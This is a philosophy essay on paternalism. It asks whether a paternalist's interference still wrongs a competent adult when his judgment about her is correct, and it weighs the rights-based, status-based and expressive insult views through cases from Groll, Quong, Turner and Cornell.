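# Is paternalism still wrong when the paternalist is right? Sovereignty, trespass and insult compared

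## Paternalism, and what it means for a wrong to depend on a mistaken judgment

Paternalism is, roughly, acting on or for a competent person for her own good without her agreement. Standard examples include requiring motorcyclists by law to wear helmets and withholding a grim diagnosis from a patient. The word came into use in the late nineteenth century, mostly for the benevolence of kings, factory owners and slave owners towards the people under them, as Kalle Grill notes in his encyclopedia entry *Paternalism* (2012). John Stuart Mill had already made the best-known attack on the practice in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that neither the state nor public opinion may force a grown person to do something merely because it would be better for him.

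Most philosophers in the liberal tradition still think something is wrong with paternalism, but they disagree about what. Some say the paternalist insults the person by judging her incapable of running her own life. Others say the decision was hers and he took it from her. Which complaint is deeper matters a good deal when the paternalist is right, but hardly at all when he is mistaken, because then she can make both.

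Daniel Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, describes two cases that differ in one detail. Fatima loves loud live music, and her doctors have told her that she may lose her hearing completely within the year unless she starts wearing earplugs. She has ignored them, and she plans to see the grindcore band Napalm Death tonight. Her friend Rob is worried about her hearing, so he hides her car keys, and she misses the concert. In the other case, Fatima can get there only in Rob's car. Rob knows that she will take it with or without his permission, so he hides his own keys.

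When Rob hides Fatima's keys, he violates her property rights, which explains some of what is wrong with his act. But he would violate the same rights if he hid them as a prank. When he hides the keys to his own car, he violates no property right of hers. Many people would still call this paternalistic, and some would say that he wrongs her. If he does, the wrong must be something other than a violation of her property rights.

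### What paternalism is, and what is wrong with it

Defining paternalism is separate from explaining what is wrong with it. Gerald Dworkin's influential early essay *Paternalism* defined it as interference with a person's liberty of action, justified only by reasons about that person's welfare, good, happiness, needs, interests or values. Rob's hiding his own keys probably doesn't count on that definition, because it is hard to see how keeping his own car to himself restricts anybody's liberty. Dworkin's later definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also called *Paternalism*, has three conditions: the paternalist interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, does so without her consent, and does so only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good. Dworkin applies these conditions to a case much like Rob's, in which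 a wife hides her own sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, and leaves open whether she limits his liberty or autonomy at all.

Grill finds the same three elements (interference, lack of consent, benevolence) in most definitions, and very often a fourth, that the paternalist considers himself in some way superior to the person he interferes with. Some philosophers make that attitude central. Jessica Begon's survey *Recent Work on Paternalism* (2016) describes two such definitions, by Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong, based on the paternalist's distrust of the other person's judgment or agency. By that standard, Rob's hiding his own keys is paternalistic after all, because he does not trust Fatima to look after her ears. Groll's own definition is based on motive but does not require distrust: a person acts paternalistically when he acts only, or overridingly, for someone else's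 good.

A definition of paternalism can settle the moral question before anyone has argued about it. If an act counts as paternalism only when it violates a right, then paternalism always violates a right, and the defender of rights wins without an argument. Dworkin advises trying for a definition in non-moral terms first and accepting a moral one only if that fails. Grill warns that a neutral definition will very likely include some acts that nobody minds and miss some that people oppose on typically anti-paternalist grounds. That drawback seems acceptable when asking whether the paternalist's accuracy matters, because a definition that requires a low opinion of the other person favours the insult view, and one that requires a rights violation favours its rivals. A rough definition by act, motive and lack of agreement avoids favouring either side.

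Not all paternalism is suspect. In a third story of Groll's, Fatima is ten years old and her father, Rob, will not let her go to the concert because of her hearing. Nobody thinks he wrongs her. (Shiffrin would not even call this paternalism, because she reserves the term for treating competent adults like children.) Philosophers usually set such cases aside by distinguishing hard from soft paternalism. Hard paternalism overrides a competent person's voluntary choice, while soft paternalism is limited to cases where the choice is not voluntary enough or the person is not competent to make it.

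Mill's example is a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. In Dworkin's version in the Stanford Encyclopedia, the man speaks only Japanese and nobody present can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe, and would let him go if he knows and means to die. A hard paternalist may think it right to keep hold of him even then. Voluntariness comes in degrees, so soft paternalists need a standard for how much is enough, and the one most often discussed comes from the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. The terms are not used consistently, and economists in particular often use "soft" for interference that is merely mild. The dispute about insult and rights concerns hard paternalism, so the relevant case is an adult Fatima who has heard what the doctors said and wants to go anyway.

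Someone who thinks hard paternalism is wrong can still think it is sometimes justified, because an act can be pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong in one real respect that other considerations may outweigh. Groll defends the Strong view, that hard paternalism is always pro tanto wrong because it always violates a right. He compares it with two alternatives. On the Moderate view, we are always justified in presuming that hard paternalism violates a right, though particular cases may turn out not to violate one. On the Weak view, much hard paternalism may be unobjectionable, but when it is objectionable, that is because it violates a right. None of these views implies that Rob must leave the keys where they are. That would follow only if the right were also absolute, and Groll does not find it plausible that hard paternalism is always unjustified.

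Grill gives the example of someone whom others force back from the edge of a cliff, saving her from certain death. He finds it incredible that the reasons for leaving her at liberty could outweigh the reasons for saving her. One can agree and still think she has a complaint. If the paternalist is right, that could either remove the complaint, so that he has nothing to apologise for, or leave it standing but outweighed. The wrong depends on a mistaken judgment only if being right removes the complaint.

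### Making the paternalist right

This suggests a test in which we keep the keys, the concert and Fatima's unwillingness the same, but suppose that Rob's judgments about her welfare and abilities are true and that he has good grounds for them. If Fatima still has a complaint, it is accuracy-insensitive. Otherwise, her complaint depended on Rob's being wrong, even if it sounded like a complaint about something else.

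The test requires a reliably correct caretaker, an agent who is right, and justified in believing it is right, about what is good for a person and how well she would choose. If Rob merely guesses right, he has still been reckless with Fatima's evening, and if he follows excellent evidence to a false conclusion, he has made her miss the concert for nothing. Either way, she has a grievance that is not about paternalism as such. No friend is reliably correct across a whole life, but Rob might be about Fatima's hearing on one evening.

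Richard Arneson's *Paternalism* (1998), in the Routledge encyclopedia, draws a similar distinction. It separates the practical argument that permitting paternalism does more harm than good in the long run from the argument that paternalism violates a right of autonomy whether or not its consequences are undesirable on the whole. But good results are different from correct judgments, since a careless paternalist can do good by luck, and one who judges correctly can fail because Fatima takes the bus. Someone who feels insulted is complaining about the paternalist's low opinion of her, not about the results. Her complaint could be justified however much good was done to her, and could still fail if that opinion turned out to be true.

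Assuming that Rob, the caretaker, is right should not mean assuming that Fatima is incompetent. If he is right that she is delirious, or that she cannot grasp what deafness is, then he is a soft paternalist and this is no longer the interesting case. He has to be right that she would choose worse for herself than he would for her, which can be true even if she is competent, since competent adults often choose badly. Grill mentions people who are fairly well informed and rational but make a mistake, are inattentive or lazy, or act on a passing impulse.

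Dworkin points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia that if a person's good includes making her own decisions, whether an intervention leaves her better off is no longer a simple factual question about health or income. Some would go further and say that nobody can make a person better off by infringing her autonomy. The objection is reasonable, but I do not think it defeats the test. Suppose the caretaker counts whatever it is worth to Fatima to run her own evening, and she still comes out ahead. To insist that this could never happen, one would have to hold that deciding for oneself always outweighs everything else in a life, which is hard to believe when the choice is between one concert and decades of hearing. The caretaker also need not impose a foreign standard of what is good. Grill observes that a patient may agree that a treatment would do her more good than harm and still refuse it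 out of fear.

Rob may be making as many as three judgments about Fatima when he hides the keys: that this choice is bad for her, that she chooses less well than he does, and that the decision is not hers. He can easily make one of these judgments without the others. A friend can notice that a sensible woman has made one bad choice without thinking that he chooses better than she does. Someone can also distrust another person's judgment before that person has made a bad choice. Begon recounts an example of Groll's in which a doctor, worried that a patient will refuse surgery, operates before the patient regains consciousness, although the patient would have agreed to it. Since the patient has not made a choice, the doctor is acting on a view about how the patient would choose rather than correcting a choice.

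Evidence bears on the judgments about welfare and ability. Audiologists can say what the concert would do to Fatima's ears, and her history with earplugs is some evidence of how she handles the risk. The reliably correct caretaker is right about both. Whether the decision is hers is a question about entitlement, which this kind of evidence can't settle. In the story of the ten-year-old, Groll stipulates separately that the father is entitled to decide whether she goes and that he decides well. Neither follows from the other. A neighbour who took the same view of the child's hearing would be just as right but would have no say. The father would still have his say even if he misjudged the volume. With the adult Fatima, Rob is in the neighbour's position, at least until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. One could claim that good enough judgment about another person's welfare brings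 authority over her, but that is a further moral claim, and it doesn't follow from the stipulation that Rob is right about her ears.

Mill also distinguished having a low opinion of someone from having a right to control him. He thought that a person can behave so foolishly that others cannot help judging him a fool, and that they would do him a service by telling him so. They may avoid his company, warn their friends about him and prefer other people when they hand out favours, but they may not act on their opinion to "the oppression of his individuality". On this view, a low opinion can be accurate and justify treating someone quite coolly without justifying control over him.

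The accuracy of the paternalist's judgment can matter to an account of paternalism in three places: the complaint against the paternalist, the boundary of what the account protects, and the reason for protecting it. An accurate judgment can weaken an account in one of these places without weakening it in another.

If she complains that "He treated me as someone who can't look after herself", the caretaker can reply that, where earplugs are concerned, she can't. Grill presses this doubt with the example of a hiker who has packed cigarettes because he finds it too hard to quit, and a friend who has no trouble tossing the packet into a mountain stream. The friend really is better able to produce this benefit, and there is usually nothing wrong with thinking oneself more able than someone else in some respect. The complaint "That was mine to decide" contains no claim about how well anybody judges,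 so the caretaker can't refute it by being right.

Even that complaint holds only within a person's domain, the set of decisions she has the right to make for herself, and the paternalist's accuracy can affect where that domain ends. If the right covers only choices that are voluntary enough, a caretaker who knows exactly how badly Fatima weighs risks may argue that her choice was not voluntary enough, so he violated no right. This is easier to argue if the threshold rises with the stakes, as in Grill's example of requiring more voluntariness before someone gives up her life than before she gives blood. Grill also offers a safeguard, which is to assess voluntariness without considering how unreasonable the choice seems. Someone who calls a choice involuntary because it will turn out badly is imposing his own standards on the chooser, which is itself paternalistic.

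Groll sketches two possible explanations of why she has the right at all. It might protect some important interest of hers, or it might be basic, something that mature adults have because they can set ends for themselves. Suppose the interest is in having her life go well, and people have the right because they generally do better when others leave them alone. Then if she reliably does better under a caretaker, the reason for the right seems to disappear in her case. She would still complain "that was mine to decide", without mentioning anyone's accuracy, but her complaint would rest on an assumption about accuracy.

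### Why Mill's best-judge argument cannot help here

The most familiar argument against paternalism rests on an assumption of this kind. Mill says that the most ordinary man or woman has, about his or her own feelings and circumstances, "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's. He adds that each person cares more about his own well-being than others do, close attachments aside. Society has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false and which outsiders may well misapply even when they are true. For Mill, the strongest argument against public interference in purely personal conduct is that when the public does interfere, it probably does so wrongly "and in the wrong place". This is the best judge argument, which Thaddeus Pope lists separately from the argument that making choices develops the person who makes them.

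Dworkin's early essay lays out the reasoning in steps. Restraint is an evil, so the burden of proof is on those who propose it. They cannot appeal to the protection of others, because the conduct concerns only the person being restrained. Only his own good could meet the burden. But compulsion either cannot advance his good or brings evils that outweigh the good it does. His own good is therefore never sufficient reason to compel him. The crucial step is the one about what compulsion can achieve, and Mill supports it with his claims about who knows best.

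Critics have mostly replied that those claims are false. James Fitzjames Stephen, a fellow utilitarian, complained that nobody had proved that most adults know their interests so well, and pursue them so steadily, that compulsion could never help them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that Mill had credited the average person with the psychology of a middle-aged man whose desires are relatively fixed. Mill himself allowed exceptions when he wrote about government intervention in general. He thought that people who lack cultivation are poor judges of its value, and that someone who makes an irrevocable commitment about the distant future has no experience to judge by. Dworkin concludes that an argument of this type can establish only a fairly weak presumption against paternalism, not the absolute ban that Mill wanted.

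The outcome of that dispute does not affect the accuracy test. Even if Mill is right in everything he says about ordinary people and ordinary meddlers, the reliably correct caretaker is by stipulation an exception. It knows Fatima's circumstances, does not rely on rough generalisations, and intervenes in the right place. Anyone who replies that people usually know their own good best is discussing a different case.

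Mill also objects that people of vigorous character rebel against compulsion, and that people who never choose get little practice in choosing. But a caretaker who is right about Fatima's good has already taken her resentment and lost practice into account. Mill's stronger argument is that the errors a person is likely to commit against advice are far outweighed by the evil of allowing others to constrain him. This can be read as a point about a general permission, since a permission for caretakers would cover a great many bad ones. If nobody can tell the good interventions from the bad, there is a strong case for a rule against all of them, and an excellent reason to distrust anyone who claims to be reliably correct, including Rob. But this argument still depends on the risk of error, his or other people's, so Fatima can't use it against a caretaker she knows to be right.

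*On Liberty* also contains an argument that Dworkin calls noncontingent because it does not depend on evidence about what compulsion achieves. On this argument, coercing a person for his own good denies his status as an independent agent, and being able to choose is a good whether or not he chooses wisely. One of Mill's examples is a country whose Muslim majority forbids everyone to eat pork. Mill thinks the only tenable objection is that the public has no business interfering with personal tastes and self-regarding concerns. He does not argue that the majority is wrong about pork. A person's taste, he says, is as much his own concern as his opinion or his purse, and an owner keeps his claim to his purse even if a thief would spend the money more sensibly. The comparison gives Fatima a complaint that her caretaker could not refute by being right. It does not yet explain, without appealing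 to who knows best, why her decisions should belong to her as a purse does.

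## The view that paternalism wrongs people by judging them incapable

Mill's comparison treats a person's decisions as hers in the way that her purse is hers. Jonathan Quong, a political philosopher in the tradition of John Rawls, instead argues in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) that a paternalist wrongs someone by acting on a low estimate of her abilities, and so failing to treat her as a free and equal citizen. If Quong is right, this complaint applies equally whether Rob hides Fatima's keys or his own.

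### Quong's argument from moral status

*What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?* (Fox 2019) quotes in full Quong's definition of paternalism, which has two conditions. The paternalist tries to improve another person's welfare, interests or values in a particular decision or situation she faces. He does so because of a negative judgment about her ability to decide or manage well enough to advance those things herself, assuming she has the relevant information. "Ability" covers rationality, willpower and the management of emotions. Rob meets both conditions in either version of Groll's story, since Fatima has already heard the doctors. If she had not heard them, and Rob hid the keys only until he could tell her what they had said, he would not count as a paternalist, because a person who lacks information may still have sound judgment.

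Fox's example shows why many philosophers give this judgment such importance. Angus has decided to stop smoking. His brother Malcolm knows that Angus has failed before, tends to give in when he sees his favourite brand, and will find the first week hardest. So every morning Malcolm buys all the cartons of that brand from the local shops. He violates none of Angus's rights, and may even leave him freer on the whole, since Angus wants to quit. But Malcolm has not discussed any of this with Angus and is treating him rather like a child, though he seems to be right about him.

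Quong's targets are mostly public policies. He argues against liberal perfectionists, who think the state should promote worthwhile ways of life, but usually without coercion, for instance by subsidising museums and parks. Billingham (2017), in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*, explains that Quong challenges them to say why the state should need to step in if everyone already has a fair share of resources. Quong thinks nearly every answer relies on expecting some citizens to use their share badly. He makes an exception for public goods, which markets undersupply even when everybody chooses rationally. So the same subsidy may or may not be paternalistic, depending on the reason for it. Nobody has to visit the museum in either case, so Quong does not explain the wrong as a loss of liberty.

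The explanation he prefers relies on Rawls's account of what citizens are like. They have two moral powers: a capacity for a sense of justice and, in Quong's words, "the capacity to plan, revise, and rationally pursue a conception of the good". Small children have not yet developed the second power. Someone who treats an adult as if she lacked it, even temporarily, demeans her, and if he thinks his own judgment or willpower is better than hers, he also sets himself above her. Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, lays the argument out in steps, which run roughly as follows:

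1. When A acts paternalistically towards B, A makes a negative judgment about B's rationality, willpower or management of her emotions.
2. Anyone who makes such a judgment either denies that B's moral status is equal to his own (the comparative version), or diminishes B's moral status (the non-comparative version), or does both.
3. It is wrong to deny that another person has equal moral status, and wrong to diminish her status.
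4. Therefore, paternalism is presumptively wrong.

Turner grants the first premise, and grants the third for the sake of argument. He rejects the second.

Quong usually calls the wrong "presumptive" or "prima facie", which could mean that there may turn out to be no wrong at all. Turner thinks Quong is best understood as describing a pro tanto wrong, because Quong holds that a policy's benefits can justify it, but that we must still weigh them against the denigration of citizens' status. Quong also accepts that the negative judgment will sometimes be well founded. So he means the complaint to apply even when the judgment is accurate, and none of the four steps depends on the judgment being mistaken.

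### Whether a justified belief can make an act wrong

Suppose Rob's judgment is true and he has excellent grounds for it. Fatima is bad at weighing a gradual loss of hearing against a good night out, and Rob has watched her do it badly for years. If the wrong is simply that he acts on this judgment, it is hard to see what he has done wrong. According to what Turner calls the epistemic justification objection, it cannot be wrong to hold a belief that one's evidence justifies, or to be moved to act by it. Anyone who denies this must say that moral reasons as well as evidence bear on what we ought to believe, and many philosophers find that implausible.

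Turner credits David Enoch's 2016 essay on paternalism with the most detailed treatment of the objection. Enoch finds it unclear what could be morally objectionable about believing that someone is likely to act irrationally if the belief is true and best supported by the evidence. Fatima may wish Rob thought her more prudent, but if she has given him plenty of evidence that she isn't, it is hard to see why he should owe her a better opinion than the evidence supports. Before Groll came to defend a right against paternalism, he held that the negative judgment makes paternalism wrong in the cases where it is wrong. Turner notes that even then, Groll found it mysterious how the judgment could make it wrong.

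A belief about someone's abilities also does not move anybody to act by itself. Fox compares it with the belief that the earth is round, which affects a sailor's preparations only because he wants to get to India. Rob wants Fatima to keep her hearing. His motive has two parts, a true belief and a kind aim, and neither looks like an insult on its own.

The second half of the objection, about being moved to act, is less secure than the first. A juror who has read a confession that the judge ruled inadmissible is justified in believing the defendant guilty, but she still must not vote to convict him on that basis. So a belief can be beyond criticism and still be the wrong thing to act on. Turner allows that acting on a justified belief might be wrong all things considered. Rob may therefore still be wrong to hide the keys, but if the objection is right, the reason must be something other than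 his low opinion of how Fatima looks after her ears. Enoch's own account of what is wrong with paternalism does not require any flaw in the belief.

That opinion need not be very low. Peter de Marneffe observed in *Avoiding Paternalism* (2006) that errors of practical judgment are normal. To think that someone is wrong about what is best for him in one decision is to think his rationality imperfect, like everybody else's, not to think him stupid. Malcolm can expect Angus to give in to a packet of cigarettes and still ask his advice about a mortgage. This makes paternalism much less insulting in ordinary cases, but it doesn't remove the insult entirely. Some competent adults are reckless with their health year after year, and a caretaker who is right about them believes something worse than that they are fallible. For those people the critic has to rely on the epistemic objection itself, and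 say that even a very low opinion does them no wrong if the evidence justifies it.

De Marneffe's observation is also a problem for Quong's wording. Quong writes of a person who "lacks" the ability to pursue her own good, at least for the time being, but someone can use an ability badly without lacking it. The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer similarly criticizes Quong's view of subsidies. He argues that subsidies, much like a shopkeeper's prices, rest on beliefs about people's dispositions, and that incentives work only because people can reason about their own good.

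Billingham replies on Quong's behalf that Quong uses "capacity" to mean roughly what Kramer means by "disposition". In one of Quong's examples, a woman thinks her boyfriend will watch football instead of finishing his conference paper, so she offers to take him to his favourite restaurant if he finishes it. He is clearly able to finish it, but Billingham still considers her offer paternalistic because she makes it for his benefit and expects him to do worse without it.

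That seems the right way to read the definition, but it makes the moral argument harder to defend. "Capacity" could mean the basic power to form plans and pursue them. Saying that an adult lacks this power would threaten her standing as a citizen, but Rob doesn't make that judgment about Fatima, and the woman with the restaurant doesn't make it either. If "capacity" means only a tendency to choose well on a certain kind of occasion, Rob does judge Fatima deficient, but it isn't obvious why that should affect her moral status.

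### Equal status and equal ability

Quong appeals to status partly because this seems to avoid the epistemic objection. A critic can ask what is wrong with a negative judgment, but no egalitarian can dismiss a denial of equal moral status in the same way. Quong therefore needs to connect the judgment to such a denial, which is difficult when the caretaker is reliably correct. If Rob is right about Fatima and the earplugs, nothing he believes about them can imply that she is not his moral equal, because she is his equal and a true statement never implies a false one.

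Turner reaches much the same result by asking what equal status could consist in. Quong needs a kind of equal status that we should not deny anyone and that a negative judgment does deny. Rob's judgment would deny Fatima equal status if that status required being equally good at choosing, but nobody thinks that equality requires equal skill at picking the prudent option. If her status does not depend on how well she chooses, everyone can agree that we should not deny it, but Rob's judgment does not do so.

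A defender of Quong might answer that moral status does depend to some extent on rational capacities, since Rawls explains citizens' status that way. But Rawlsians generally treat the basis of status as a "range property", meaning that everyone whose capacities fall within a certain wide range has the same status, just as all the points inside a circle are equally inside it. To deny Fatima's status, Rob would have to judge that she falls outside the range altogether. That judgment is false if she is competent, and if she is not, Rob is a soft paternalist. So a reliably correct caretaker does not make any of the judgments that would threaten a competent adult's status. Someone wrongly judged incompetent does have a serious complaint, but it is about the mistake.

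The comparative version also fails. It depends on the paternalist's thinking himself superior, and Turner distinguishes two ways he might do so. Rob might think he is better than Fatima at deciding what is good for her, or that he is better at running his own life than she is at running hers. Quong means the second, since he complains that the paternalist frequently sees a defect in the other person's judgment or willpower and none in his own. But Rob could treat Fatima paternalistically while being hopeless with money himself and glad when she hides his credit card. A legislator can vote for a tax on sugary drinks because she knows how many she drinks herself. When the paternalist is the state as an abstract body, Turner thinks the second comparison makes no sense, because the state "doesn't drink Coke or wear seatbelts". A reliably correct caretaker need not hold this second opinion either.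 Even if it did, and the opinion were true, the opinion would still be a comparison of abilities.

In *Moral Status and the Wrongness of Paternalism*, Birks (2014) rejects the moral status argument for a different reason. He argues that it is both too narrow and too broad, and that it can't explain why some of the most objectionable paternalism is wrong. If he is right, the argument would be an incomplete theory even if its second premise were repaired.

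### Treating people as if they were capable

Quong denies that good evidence clears the paternalist. He says that even a justified paternalistic policy treats citizens as if they could not make effective decisions about their own good, and that this still harms their moral status. He challenges critics to claim that paternalistic policies pose "no threat at all" to it. This argument has the form needed to pass the accuracy test, because it keeps the complaint in place while allowing other considerations to outweigh it. But it assumes that there is a harm to weigh, and there is none if an accurate judgment leaves a person's moral status unchanged. Turner accepts the challenge, and says it is entirely plausible that a negative opinion of someone's judgment or willpower does nothing to her moral status.

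He also asks how much we would diminish someone's status by judging her incapable. Presumably we would diminish it more by thinking her thoroughly reckless than by thinking her a little careless. But then the status we accord people would depend on our estimates of their abilities, which is what philosophers introduced the idea of equal moral status to avoid.

Perhaps equality requires us to treat people *as if* they had an equal capacity for rational choice, whatever we know about them. The complaint would then stand however good Rob's evidence was, because he would be wrong to use it. Turner answers that if equal status requires this, we have reason to reject equal status. The paternalist can say that we ought to treat people as having the abilities they actually have, out of respect for their individuality or concern for how their lives go. Turner grants that we sometimes have reason to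 act as if something were true when it isn't, but he can't find such a reason here. Recognising what a person is like doesn't reduce the moral consideration she deserves, so we don't need to pretend in order to give it to her.

Treating people equally doesn't require pretending that they are equally capable. Election officials can count careless and careful voters' ballots equally without supposing that both studied the candidates equally well, because each voter has a right to one vote. If the demand to treat Fatima as capable means something like this, it is reasonable, and it holds even if Rob's judgment of her is accurate. But then it amounts to the claim that the decision belongs to her, and Rob's opinion of her abilities plays no part in explaining why paternalism wrongs her.

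Ian Carter's idea of "opacity respect" is a more careful version of the reply. It means not looking behind the exterior people present and refusing to evaluate their varying capacities. Carter thinks it especially suits political institutions. Because it requires only that we refrain from evaluating people, it escapes the charge that we are making up flattering stories about them. Turner doubts that respect requires so much restraint, and thinks a state with some responsibility for its citizens' welfare may assess how rationally they choose. If Carter is right, though, an official could wrong someone by examining her competence, even if the official's conclusion was correct. This complaint is about prying, so it seems weaker against a friend like Rob, who knows about Fatima's earplugs because he goes to concerts with her.

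The objection could also appeal to the word "free" in "free and equal". Gerald Dworkin came to think that being recognised as the kind of creature who can make choices has intrinsic value, and that having choices does not. One might say that Rob fails to recognise Fatima as such a creature. But nobody is perfectly rational, so recognising someone as able to choose can only mean recognising that she has an imperfect ability to do so. Turner points out that this is compatible with thinking that she sometimes uses that ability badly. If reaching that conclusion were itself disrespectful, we would again have to say that some well-founded beliefs are not allowed.

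Some liberals don't accept the framework that makes Quong's explanation attractive. As Billingham reports, Chris Mills argues that Quong's account of status is distinctively Rawlsian, although Quong presents it as one that liberals in general share. Someone who thinks that autonomy is what we should respect and promote in citizens may see nothing wrong with paternalism that protects it. Quong objects that this view permits some paternalism, and that reasonable people disagree about how much autonomy matters. But these are defects only if we assume his own political theory, and someone who doesn't share it could accept both points.

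### Whether a belief can itself wrong someone

The epistemic objection assumes that evidence alone determines what we ought to believe. Some philosophers deny this and argue that doxastic wronging is possible, meaning that we can wrong a person by what we believe about her, not only by what we do or say. Suppose a visitor to a hospital assumes that a woman in the corridor is a nurse because most of the women who work there are nurses. She is a surgeon, and she minds the assumption. She might also mind it if she were a nurse. If so, we can wrong someone by believing something true about her.

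Højlund applies this idea to paternalism, starting from relational egalitarianism, the view that justice requires people to relate to one another as equals. Bengtson and Munch (2024), in *What Relational Egalitarians Should (Not) Believe*, quote Højlund's claim that believing others are unlikely to effectively advance their own good "implies a failure to regard them as equals" in their moral agency. Højlund concludes that we need more evidence than usual to justify believing that a competent adult can't be trusted with her own affairs. Epistemologists call this moral encroachment, by analogy with the better-known idea that practical stakes can raise the standard of evidence. For example, a cook may need only a glance at the label to believe that a sauce contains no nuts, but should check more carefully if a guest has a severe allergy.

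This is a sensible warning to people who act on hunches. If Rob had decided that Fatima was irresponsible after seeing her forget her earplugs once, she could fairly say that he had judged too quickly. But enough evidence can meet even a higher standard. The caretaker in the test has as much evidence as anyone could ask for, so it has not wronged her in this way. Højlund also doesn't treat the moral reason as decisive. When people are about to jeopardise their lives, mobility or future autonomy, equality may sometimes call for paternalism and the beliefs that make it rational. Enoch goes further and argues that such attempts to loosen the tie between belief and evidence fail.

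To keep the complaint, one would have to say that the belief wrongs Fatima however strong the evidence is. The hospital example doesn't support that. The woman in the corridor is bothered because the visitor drew a conclusion about her from facts about other people, but Rob's evidence is Fatima's own behaviour. It would be odd if an audiologist wronged her by noticing from her file that she doesn't follow advice. It would be odder still in Angus's case, because Angus probably knows that he gives in when he sees his favourite brand. If he may believe this about himself, it is hard to see why Malcolm may not.

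Bengtson and Munch cast doubt on the strong claim by considering a much uglier belief. They imagine Connor, a white racist who believes that black people are morally inferior. He has read a treatise so complicated that he can't work out how one ought to treat inferiors, and his belief never affects how he acts or deliberates. Bengtson and Munch go through the reasons that relational egalitarians give for relating as equals and find none that shows Connor's belief to be an injustice.

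Samuel Scheffler, for instance, requires people in an egalitarian relationship to be disposed to give each other's strong interests equal weight in their decisions, and Connor does so. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen appeals to fairness, but Connor's belief is unfair only if black people have a claim that he not hold it, which is the point in dispute. It also isn't enough that the belief is false, since justice doesn't require us to have true beliefs about every subject (nuclear physics, for example).

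Many readers will still feel that Connor wrongs people by thinking as he does, and Bengtson and Munch do not claim to have ruled out every argument for that. They are also discussing injustice within one theory, and a belief might wrong somebody without being unjust in that sense. But anyone who has trouble explaining how Connor's false belief, which is directly about moral rank, could be a wrong in itself will have more trouble with Rob's true belief about earplugs.

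Rob, unlike Connor, acts on his belief, so Fatima can complain about how he treats her. Cornell (2015), in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, holds that a paternalistic act is wrong because of what it expresses. Fox holds that it is wrong because it lacks recognition respect, the respect owed to a person for her status. On either account, Fatima would not need to show that Rob's belief wronged her before he touched the keys.

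### What remains as a worry about stigma

Turner thinks Quong is right that paternalism threatens a person's status, but that the status at stake is social rather than moral. Moral status is the consideration a person deserves regardless of her personal qualities, and nobody can lower it by thinking badly of her. Social status is her standing in other people's eyes, together with the view she comes to take of herself as a result. People often lose it over trivial shortcomings. Quong's talk of a "threat" therefore makes better sense if it refers to social status. Denying that Fatima is an equal doesn't threaten to make her unequal, but letting it be known that she needs looking after may well lower her in her friends' eyes.

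This complaint still applies when the paternalist is right, at least in one respect. An accurate judgment can stigmatise a person as much as a false one, and perhaps more, since she can't refute it. Turner thinks the danger of stigma may even justify a presumption against paternalistic policies in some societies, especially where class and wealth already divide people. But that danger depends on how people happen to treat those who need help. In a more equal society, citizens might regard a seat-belt law as a precaution against lapses that everyone is prone to. Turner adds that if paternalistic policies do lead to contempt, this is as much a reason to change the attitudes as to change the policies.

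The complaint about stigma depends on what people think, so it also depends on what they know. If Rob hides the keys and lets Fatima believe that she lost them, nobody looks down on her, and she has no reason to think less of herself, except perhaps for being careless with keys. The deception therefore reduces the stigma. Most people would say that it makes what Rob did worse, so stigma can't be their only objection.

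Damage to Fatima's social status harms her, so a caretaker who is right about what is good for her has already taken it into account, along with her resentment. She could still object on behalf of others, since a policy that benefits her might encourage contempt for people like her, and being right about her own welfare does not answer that objection.

Accuracy may even make the stigma harder to avoid. Quong thinks a friend's paternalism is easier to justify than the state's, because a friend can act on detailed knowledge of the person while the law treats everyone alike. Turner thinks treating everyone alike is an advantage. A general law implies that some people will choose badly, but it doesn't say which people. A caretaker that intervenes only when it knows a particular person is about to make a mistake singles that person out.

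Turner illustrates the point with two letters. In one, an anonymous busybody who thinks that people in general undervalue nature posts free tickets to a natural park through random letterboxes. In the other, she explains that she has noticed the recipient, among other acquaintances, failing to appreciate nature. Turner finds the second letter far more objectionable, although it draws on much better information. Learning the writer's opinion of her can be painful for the recipient even if she suspects it is justified, but Turner doesn't think the writer has failed to respect her in Quong's sense. The same discomfort can also arise without paternalism. A friend who left Fatima's keys on the table and told her how reckless she was being could hurt her in the same way, and Mill thought that such a friend would be doing her a service.

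## Whether a true judgment can still insult

If a stranger stops a man in the street to tell him that he is overweight, the man has a grievance even if he doesn't dispute his weight. Nicolas Cornell uses this example in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* to defend a version of the insult view that applies even when the paternalist is right. For Cornell, the insult depends on what an act expresses, which can differ from what the person doing it believes, so the paternalist need not have a low opinion of anybody.

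### Paternalism as a message

Cornell reaches this theory by rejecting two others. One is that paternalism is objectionable because it is coercive. Turner (2023), in *On the expressive theory of paternalism*, examines the two cases that Cornell uses against it. In each, a husband thinks his wife works too much. The first husband gets her secretary to move her appointments, turns up at her office unannounced and takes her sailing for the weekend, refusing to take no for an answer. The second hides his wife's work phone, rearranges her office and fails to pass on messages so that she will choose to work less, but he never forces her to do anything. The first husband is more coercive, yet Cornell finds his behaviour permissible and the second husband's objectionable.

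The other theory is that the paternalist's intention makes his act wrong. But Cornell points out that legislators treat "it would be paternalistic" as a reason to vote against a helmet law. That would make little sense if whether the law was paternalistic depended on why their colleagues were voting for it. People can also insult each other unintentionally, for instance by making an otherwise harmless joke to someone who has just lost a child.

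On Cornell's account, A's act is paternalistic towards B if and only if it gives B some benefit (not necessarily a net benefit) and implicitly expresses the claim that A knows better than B what will benefit B. The claim must concern something normally within B's control. Cornell includes the benefit condition because merely yelling "I know better than you" at someone is not paternalism. Claims about willpower count too, since Malcolm doesn't think Angus is confused about whether smoking is good for him. A paternalistic act is wrong to the extent that what it expresses is insulting, and Cornell thinks no further explanation is needed.

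In one of Cornell's examples, a park ranger puts up a sign prohibiting people from climbing on some rocks, to protect delicate lichens. The rocks include a challenging ledge where there have been accidents, so climbers take the sign as a comment on their ability to look after themselves. Although the ranger never thought about the climbers, Cornell says that she has been paternalistic by accident. Turner finds it more natural to say that the climbers have made a reasonable mistake about her, but admits that intuitions about such examples vary too much to settle the matter.

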